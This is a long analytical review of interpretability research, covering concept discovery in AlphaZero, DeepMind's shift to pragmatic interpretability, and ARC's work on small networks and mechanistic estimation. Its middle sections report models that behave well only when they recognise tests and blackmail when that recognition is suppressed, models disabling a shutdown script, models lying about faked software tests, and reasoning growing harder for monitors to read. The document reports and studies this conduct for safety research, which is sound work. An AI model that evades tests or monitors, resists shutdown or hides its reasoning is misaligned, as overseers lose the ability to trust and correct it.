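A network might also compute with concepts that people don't have. In that case researchers could isolate a feature perfectly and still be unable to say what it means.

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play it far better than people do and people have a rich vocabulary for it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy,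 but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers might hold concepts that people lack, or the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who had also worked on the saliency-map tests, helped test whether people could learn such concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They looked for directions in its activations along which the chosen line scored higher than the rejected one at every step, and treated each direction as a possible concept.

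They then checked whether each candidate concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and testing that version on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check that the remaining concepts were new, they kept only those that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from games between human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

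Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

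This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The filtering also favoured concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that are harder to teach.

The researchers also had trouble putting the concepts into words. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers described the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board and warned that any such label oversimplifies it. The grandmasters may therefore have gained a skill but not an explanation they could write down, and reverse-engineering requires such an explanation.

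This matters more outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins. It notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists need to explain their methods to one another. It also reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, warns that computers will probably soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. Krenn hopes other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

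### What optimists must assume

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model uses it but people can't translate it into terms they understand, even with effort and good explanations. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, and they name this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable intelligent system, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define which systems are suitable.

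Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to a basic result in computer science, that a general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps people can likewise understand any explanation if they have enough time, notes and tools. But a person can follow every multiplication in a network without learning why it gives the answers it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they ask other researchers to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

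For safety, the weak form may be enough to find and fix many faults, but Olah's hope of establishing that a model will never lie requires the strong form. Even the strong form implies only that an explanation exists, while the hardness results concern how long it might take to find one.

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford University, thinks such doubts are a reason to look for better methods. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) shares Ho's view that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists have not given up. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks complexity alone makes research pointless, but a weaker one to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who think biologists succeed by studying organisms at a higher level than their smallest parts.

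Potts has better evidence against the claim that interpretability has produced nothing. In 2013, two researchers used a new method of visualising a network to design an image classifier that was then the best available. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, later led to better designs for another family of language models. These examples show that partial insight into networks can help engineers improve them, but not that anyone can explain a whole network.

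Potts concedes the most on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its circuits played a part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for the long term. Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a success story, though the auditors did not need to reverse-engineer the model.

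## The view that partial understanding is enough

People who doubt that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a large model may still think it is worth looking inside one. Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever partial understanding helps with a chosen practical problem. Its best-known defence is a 1 December 2025 post in which Smith and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the team and helped found the field. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

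### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Part of the reason was disappointment with the field's results, including the team's own. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into a readable list of features. It judged progress mainly by how closely the autoencoder's output matched the original activations. New designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how much a reduction mattered if some error remained. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team learned more when it began to ask what people could do with the tool. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find.

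The team also thought the task was getting harder. Models now work over many turns, use outside tools and choose their words partly at random, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network. Work on models designed to be interpretable had made some progress, but there was no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

Smith and colleagues suspect that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also improve its performance. They think the field's successes came from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. They are willing to ignore the tail or look for limits on how much it can matter. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about unusual cases suggests that the tail may contain the most dangerous behaviour.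 So whether partial understanding is enough depends on the problem. An auditor may need only the main factors to explain why a model keeps doing something, but ruling out a rare disaster requires understanding the tail as well.

The other reason for the change was that, by the end of 2025, researchers could study worrying behaviour in real models, including models behaving differently when they recognise a test. Before 2025, people had theorised about this behaviour but had seen only minor examples. Researchers could also train a model to have a particular hidden goal and check whether their methods found it.

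The DeepMind team can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and they don't ask anyone to stop pursuing it. They consider it one bet among several and think an additional researcher would probably do more good on problems closer to safety. More controversially, they want ambitious projects to be judged by their results on practical tasks. Gao's strictest tests measure how completely an explanation accounts for a model, so he and the team disagree about what counts as progress as well as how to achieve it.

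Their argument also depends partly on timing. They want their work to pay off within about ten years and particularly value work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. They think frequent feedback speeds up research on any schedule, but someone confident that AGI is much further away has less reason to share their urgency.

### How the method works

The team's researchers can't test their methods on the systems they most want to make safe, because those systems don't exist yet. A focused project therefore starts with an account of how it could help AGI go well. From this the researchers choose a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. They imagine succeeding at the proxy task, and if that wouldn't make them more confident of progress toward the North Star, they need a different task.

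| Distant goal | Proxy task today |
|---|---|
| Stop future models from acting differently during tests | Suppress the effects of test recognition in a current model |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a known goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Detect deception by future systems | Catch current models in lies that arise naturally, such as lies about faked software tests |
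| Control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue | Train on data in which every example has the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

The researchers try the simplest methods first. They might change the prompt or read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They might also write the first few words of an answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Linear probes also take little effort, as does steering, which means adding to or subtracting from a model's activations to change what it does. Researchers should develop complicated new methods only when the simple ones fail, but they can still try new ideas. In the project on misleading cues, several ideas failed before the researchers found they could remove the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

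Other projects start from curiosity, with no task in mind. For these, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. The researchers then look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they find none and want to continue, the team recommends a single time-limited extension.

In an exploratory project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin investigated what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed sharply at only a few points, mainly at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was reasonably good at backtracking. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points.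 To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is better evidence than finding a feature that seems to represent backtracking, because the hybrid could have failed.

### The model that recognised its tests

The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

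Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model. In Nanda's description, the researchers took the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and one telling it that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a direction that should correspond to test recognition:

v = a(test) − a(real user).

Researchers steer with this direction, v, by replacing the model's activations a with a − cv as it runs, where c sets the strength of the change. When steering partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

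The researchers achieved this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. A single pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better. More realistic tests were the obvious alternative, but they are difficult to write because the model can detect text written by another model.

The 8% figure is less certain than the conclusion that the tests had stopped working. The direction v captures every internal difference between the two prompts. If one of those differences relates to bad behaviour, subtracting v might cause misbehaviour that the model would not otherwise have shown. Smith and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. Researchers could subtract unrelated directions of the same size to see whether any disturbance that large makes the model misbehave, but this wouldn't show whether v has a side effect of its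 own.

Lindsey's team also found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike some other directions, did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The model may still have recognised the test without saying so, or the directions that produced blackmail may have done more than suppress recognition. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities only by checking whether the model still mentions a test.

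### The model that seemed to resist shutdown

The DeepMind team's main example did not require looking inside the model. In this experiment, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and runs a command to get each new one. At some point it learns that running the command again will shut it down before it has finished the set. The shutdown depends on a script that the model can disable. Models sometimes disable it even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation.

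The researchers read the chain of thought of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the instructions had confused it. It could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They investigated no further because this simple method had worked.

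Confusion is a good explanation, but a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also comply with a sufficiently firm instruction. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because the same sentence in the prompt would fix both problems. The distinction would matter when nobody had thought to include that sentence. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Smith and colleagues could not examine those models, but speculated that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

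The team now thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis and from combining several kinds of evidence. It no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. But reading a chain of thought helps only if the model writes out the reasoning that matters.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, Lindsey reported that this was becoming less reliable, and gave that as one reason for the Anthropic team's move away from its long-standing aim of full understanding. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who check only what the models write will miss more. Lindsey's team is therefore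 working on monitors that inspect activations directly.

This makes practical work on a model's internals more urgent, but it also makes the approach that worked for Gemini less dependable. If the model had done the same task without writing out its reasoning, the researchers would have had to find the conflict between its instructions some other way.

Anthropic's team also spends more time investigating misbehaviour. Claude and other models have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced its decision. Nanda suggested a similar use for interpretability in 2025. If a model put a security hole in important monitoring code, he said, people would need a rigorous account of what had happened before they could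 decide whether the model was confused or dangerous.

Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect whether models behave as their developers intend. The team still does basic science, including work that describes models at different levels of abstraction. For example, Anthropic reports finding a kind of mental workspace in Claude, which holds internal thoughts that don't appear in its output.

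The similarity between the two leading companies' changes is significant, but they did not make them entirely independently. The DeepMind team's leading example came from Lindsey's team, and Lindsey discussed the two approaches with members of the DeepMind team. Both teams also work for companies that need to find problems in models before release. Their decisions are good evidence about what helps with that work now, but much weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible in the long run.

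### Whether curiosity produces bigger breakthroughs

The first commenter on the DeepMind post worried that choosing projects this way steers people away from important science. The commenter argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. He might have achieved less if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

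Newton shows what curiosity can achieve but not how often it succeeds, because people remember far fewer of the curious researchers whose ideas led nowhere. The DeepMind team accepts that the objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The team wants some people to do it but expects too many to choose it anyway because they find it appealing.

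Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that several practical lines of safety research could determine whether a catastrophe happens. The first commenter clarified that practical work might reduce risk, but only with some luck. In their view, a more scientific approach could help people understand intelligence itself and know in advance that a safety method would work. The second commenter agreed that practical research might not provide that assurance. Both think practical work could help, so they mainly disagree about how far people should rely on it without such assurance.

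The experience of Lindsey's team supports the case for curiosity, at least in some settings. Smith and colleagues report that the Sonnet project began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. In another project, led by Christina Lu, the researchers spent a month or two asking what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to it. This gave them their first measurable question, which was whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules. A two-week limit with one extension might have ended the project before they reached that question.

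Smith and colleagues think Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it has early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover, and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. This is plausible, but it means Smith and colleagues' main example came from a team that did not follow their method. The example is better evidence for simple techniques and partial understanding than for choosing a proxy task at the start.

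### When a proxy task stops working

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector might catch only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives people without saying so. The more researchers tune a method to one task, the more likely they are to exploit its peculiarities. Partial detectors have a similar weakness when developers train models against them.

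Smith and colleagues advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to test their methods on different kinds of data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their post, objects that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped working, or who should check and when. The Sonnet case illustrates the problem, because Anthropic's tests were themselves a proxy for how the model would behave in real use. A fall to 0% was surprising enough for people to investigate, but they might have accepted a fall from 8% to 5% as a real improvement.

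Researchers sometimes notice such faults and design better tasks. In the exercise where people looked for a model's hidden goal, they could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Some of the successful approaches were therefore little more than sophisticated text searches, and the DeepMind team doubted that they would work in a real case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model using the team's method for describing activations in words. These agents did better than agents using other methods and could succeed even without the training data, so text searches can't explain all of their success.

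### Whether results crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, raises the different objection that pragmatic interpretability will let improving a chosen measure, such as a monitor's accuracy, displace learning about the model. The approach is supposed to value both. But studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and this work has to compete with simpler methods. The post argues that if scores decide which projects continue, only those that beat the simpler methods will, whether or not anyone learned something from them.

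The DeepMind team's position partly answers this objection, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, members of the team had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which researchers can check. The team also considers comparison with simpler methods crucial for projects that propose a new method, but less important for those that aim to explain something. This answers the objection in principle, but it works in practice only if the people who decide which projects continue count a successful prediction as progress even when no safety score has improved.

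The blog post's main example is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for describing activations. The model that writes the descriptions can add its own inferences, so a description might include something that the activation does not contain. Researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. The post concludes that the method fails as a way of understanding models and might eventually fail as a safety tool. The post is right that the method doesn't reveal a mechanism, but its warning about safety is less convincing so far, since the method helped the auditing agents and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies by independent means. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is arguably a better example of the trade-off, because it gave Anthropic a more informative safety test but did little to explain how the model recognises such tests.

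## What would count as understanding a model fully

Much of the dispute about full understanding is about what the phrase means, and the people arguing seldom define it. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses a contest where this problem arose. Stephen Casper had asked people to find the secret rule behind the labels that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had learned to produce. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find the rule, but they learned something important about the network and made a strong case that finding the rule would not be feasible. Casper marked the problem "solved", with an asterisk, even though nobody could write down what the network computed.

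Researchers have proposed several definitions of full understanding. It could mean that a person can answer any question about the model, or that written descriptions can replace its parts. It could also mean having a short proof of how well the model performs, or an estimate of its performance deduced from the weights. A model could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

### Answers and replacements

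The commenter who thought full understanding was unattainable used the first definition. It is close to what people ordinarily mean by knowing a subject, but it is hard to test because there are always more questions to ask, no matter how many a person has answered correctly. The definition therefore also needs a rule for choosing the questions.

Gao's test of feature explanations suggests a definition that is easier to score. Researchers would fully understand a model if they could replace every part with predictions made from a written description and lose no performance. But because performance is averaged over many inputs, the score would look perfect even if the descriptions missed something the model does once in a million inputs.

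Good performance also doesn't show that a description captured the original method. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), researchers described transformers for 17 tasks in at most 200 words each and rebuilt each one twice from its description. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, the originals, the rebuilt models and a set of control models all scored 100%, so accuracy could not distinguish them. But the rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the controls had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions therefore seem to have conveyed something about how to do the tasks efficiently. However, these networks were designed to be transparent, and a description of a trained network may not fit into 200 words.

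### Short proofs of performance

Anyone can prove how accurate a small model is by running it on every possible input, but a much shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proof length to measure understanding.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. From the weights, the researchers worked out that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input contains 20 and 22, 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as 20 and dominates the output.

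The researchers then wrote proofs that relied on this account to different degrees. Where the account left something unexplained, they had to assume the worst case.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's internal paths separately and check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
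| Also use the account of how the head ranks numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs required more understanding of the models and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention fitted the simple account more closely, which suggests that the method measures faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9%, even though the researchers understood the models just as well.

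Compounding errors are a bigger difficulty. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together, and each simplification introduced only a small error. But to prove a bound on the total error, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They studied models with one layer, and errors can compound further with each added layer.

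The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, funded the project but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. Its 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between a network's parts, and that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is no reason to expect any other proportion. ARC therefore prefers to make estimates that assume there is no structure, and to revise them when someone points some out. It applied this approach to the same kind of model and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

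### Predicting performance from the weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks meant as a test for anyone trying to understand networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks with lists of numbers. ARC attributes the field's neglect of such models to "lingering philosophical confusion" about what full understanding means. It proposes defining an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of how well the model performs, deduced from the weights instead of inferred from a sample of outputs.

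The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition here either. A researcher at ARC explained in June 2026 that a mechanistic estimate may not assume that a network's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. A mechanistic estimate can include those hundred results, but its predictions for all other inputs must come from the weights.

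The ban makes sense for a model that might behave well only when someone is testing it. It could also help with rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the catastrophe once would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results to get one in 10¹⁸.

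An explanation could give the right answer to a question simply by containing it, so ARC requires the same explanation to give good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. This brings the definition closer to one based on a person's ability to answer any question, except that the questions are numerical and an algorithm answers them.

The more practical of ARC's two ways to score mechanistic estimates compares their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a model is right 95.3% of the time and researchers test it on 10,000 random inputs, their estimate of its accuracy will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. To make the error ten times smaller, they need 100 times as many inputs. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its average squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. Because one estimate might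 be right by luck, researchers can add noise to the weights and average the method's error over many altered copies of the model.

The other way, surprise accounting, is stricter and supplies the definition of full understanding. It counts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total is

surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

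ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, its 256 correct outputs are like 256 coins that all landed heads, so the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total, including that one bit, drops to about 107 bits. The complete explanation is that the circuit's bottom half computes the opposite of its top half, and one of two opposites is always true. Checking that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the output.

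On this definition, researchers fully understand a trained model when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. If training in effect picked one possibility out of 2⁴⁰, the target is 40 bits. A list of stored facts can also count as a full explanation if nothing shorter accounts for the behaviour. But the total surprise depends on what someone considers possible beforehand. The OR gate would have added more than one bit of surprise if the circuit could have used other kinds of gate.

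### A model with ten parameters

One of the smallest models in ARC's collection reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here is just the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it reads one number at a time and updates a few hidden values as it goes. It has two hidden neurons, A and B, both starting at zero. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that each new number enters A with a weight of +1 and B with a weight of −1. After the model reads x₀,

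A = ReLU(x₀) and B = ReLU(−x₀).

A therefore stores x₀ if it is positive, and B stores its size if it is negative. After the model reads x₁, the new values are

A′ = ReLU(−aA + bB + x₁) and B′ = ReLU(cA − dB − x₁).

In the trained model, a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. The model then gives each position a score,

score₀ = pA′ − qB′ and score₁ = −rA′ + sB′,

where p, q, r and s are all positive, and it chooses the position with the higher score. Its answer depends only on the sign of the difference:

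Δ = score₁ − score₀ = (q + s)B′ − (p + r)A′.

Δ should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the inputs divide into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, Δ has the linear form k₀x₀ − k₁x₁, with k₀ and k₁ positive.

| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Coefficients | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ positive, x₁ above cx₀ | A′ | k₀ < k₁ | Position 0, correct |
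| x₀ positive, x₁ between ax₀ and cx₀ | Both | k₀ ≈ k₁ | Almost always correct |
| x₀ positive, x₁ below ax₀ | B′ | k₀ > k₁ | Position 1, correct |
| x₀ negative, x₁ above dx₀ | A′ | k₀ > k₁ | Position 0, correct |
| x₀ negative, x₁ between bx₀ and dx₀ | Both | k₀ ≈ k₁ | Almost always correct |
| x₀ negative, x₁ below bx₀ | B′ | k₀ < k₁ | Position 1, correct |

The model is always correct in four of the wedges. For example, if x₀ is positive and x₁ is above cx₀, only A′ is on, so Δ is negative. This is correct because c is at least 1, so x₁ is larger than x₀.

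Mistakes are possible only where both neurons are on, in the two wedges that contain the line x₀ = x₁. For positive x₀, Δ there is

[a(p + r) + c(q + s)]x₀ − (p + r + q + s)x₁.

If the two coefficients were equal, the model would switch its answer exactly where x₀ equals x₁. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so it switches along a slightly tilted line instead. The model is wrong in the two wedges between these lines, which each span about 1/4,096 of a radian, or 1/2,048 together. The test inputs come from a Gaussian distribution in which every direction from the origin is equally likely. Since a full circle is 2π radians, the model should be wrong on about 1/(2π × 2,048) of inputs, or about 1 in 13,000.

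This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. It also shows how to correct the model. If a to d and p to s are all set to 1, Δ becomes 2(x₀ − x₁) and the model makes no mistakes.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of a, b, c and d is larger or smaller than 1.
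- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe wedges.
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two wedges, since a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ costs 11 bits each time.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains afterwards. (The 4 bits are arguably unnecessary, because in each safe wedge the ratio of the coefficients is a, b, c or d, and the first step has already checked their sizes.) ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. That match is a judgement rather than a measurement, so even here the claim of full understanding is less exact than the error rate.

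### The models with 32 and 432 parameters

Going through the linear regions one by one soon becomes infeasible, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-parameter model reads three numbers with four hidden neurons and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the model's weights to cover several regions with one check. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and the researchers believe they more or less fully understand the model, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

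The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Here the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit. When a new number x arrives, their values change to approximately

n₂′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄) and n₄′ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

If the inputs are 3, 5 and 4, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The two neurons sum to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number so far has been negative. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of this sum. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar but leave one particular recent number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

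ARC built a model by hand that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums with 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate. But ARC could not show that the trained model works the same way. It had explained five of the trained model's neurons, but most of the other 11 had denser connections, and most of the trained model's neurons had no known counterpart in the handmade one. ARC had also not dealt with the errors in its approximations, which grew with more complicated neurons. It concluded that it had not fully understood the model because it had no estimate of the model's accuracy that was competitive with sampling. ARC made producing such an estimate a public challenge and said it would regard a solution as a major breakthrough.

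### Attempts since January 2026

One of the readers who took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo* found that the signals entering four of the neurons depend almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula based on these three quantities explained about 99% of the variation, but closer to 95% for some subsets of inputs. The reader had a partial idea of how the weights produced this pattern, had not examined ten of the neurons, and did not know how the model tracks the position of the second-largest number.

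Martin Keane found that the model's accuracy rose to 100% when every input except the largest two was set to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also switched neurons off and found that almost every one mattered. Keane was asked to turn this description into an estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. In response, Keane worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once those are known, several steps combine into a single linear calculation. Keane was unsure whether this fulfilled the request.

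ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported progress on an easier problem in May 2026. For networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, its methods predicted the average output more accurately than sampling did, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The methods follow an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is also given the history of how training chose the weights. But the existing methods depend on random weights and don't track the patterns that training creates.

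ARC later launched a contest on the competition site AIcrowd, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The contest's second phase used networks of 16 layers with 1,024 neurons each and closed in October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Even a striking result on these random networks would leave the AlgZoo challenge open, because its 432-parameter model is trained. ARC's May and June research updates reported no solution to that challenge from people or AI agents. In the June update, the ARC researcher wrote that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

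### Whether the standard is too strict

By everyday standards, people understand quite a lot about the 432-parameter model. They know what several neurons compute, and they can build a better model for the same task. They can't explain why the trained model is wrong 4.7% of the time rather than 1% or 10%, but for many purposes this hardly matters. For example, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising its tests without being able to predict anything about the model's accuracy from its weights. A standard by which such work fails is too strict to be a general test of whether interpretability is useful.

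The standard may not be too strict for someone who wants assurance about rare disasters, because the errors are then what most needs explaining. Its practical version, matching sampling, is also easier to meet than full understanding, and ARC says that partial success could help estimate the probability of rare events.

In another respect the standard is lenient, because it doesn't require any person to understand anything. ARC expects that a full explanation of a neural network could be as long and as unreadable as the network, and it wants an algorithm to read it. In AlgZoo, ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability. The results on random networks show that the approach can succeed without interpretability. The estimates are excellent, even though those networks have learned nothing and so contain no procedure to recover. An algorithm might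 one day produce equally good estimates for a large language model without bringing us any closer to the account that Gao hopes people will be able to read.

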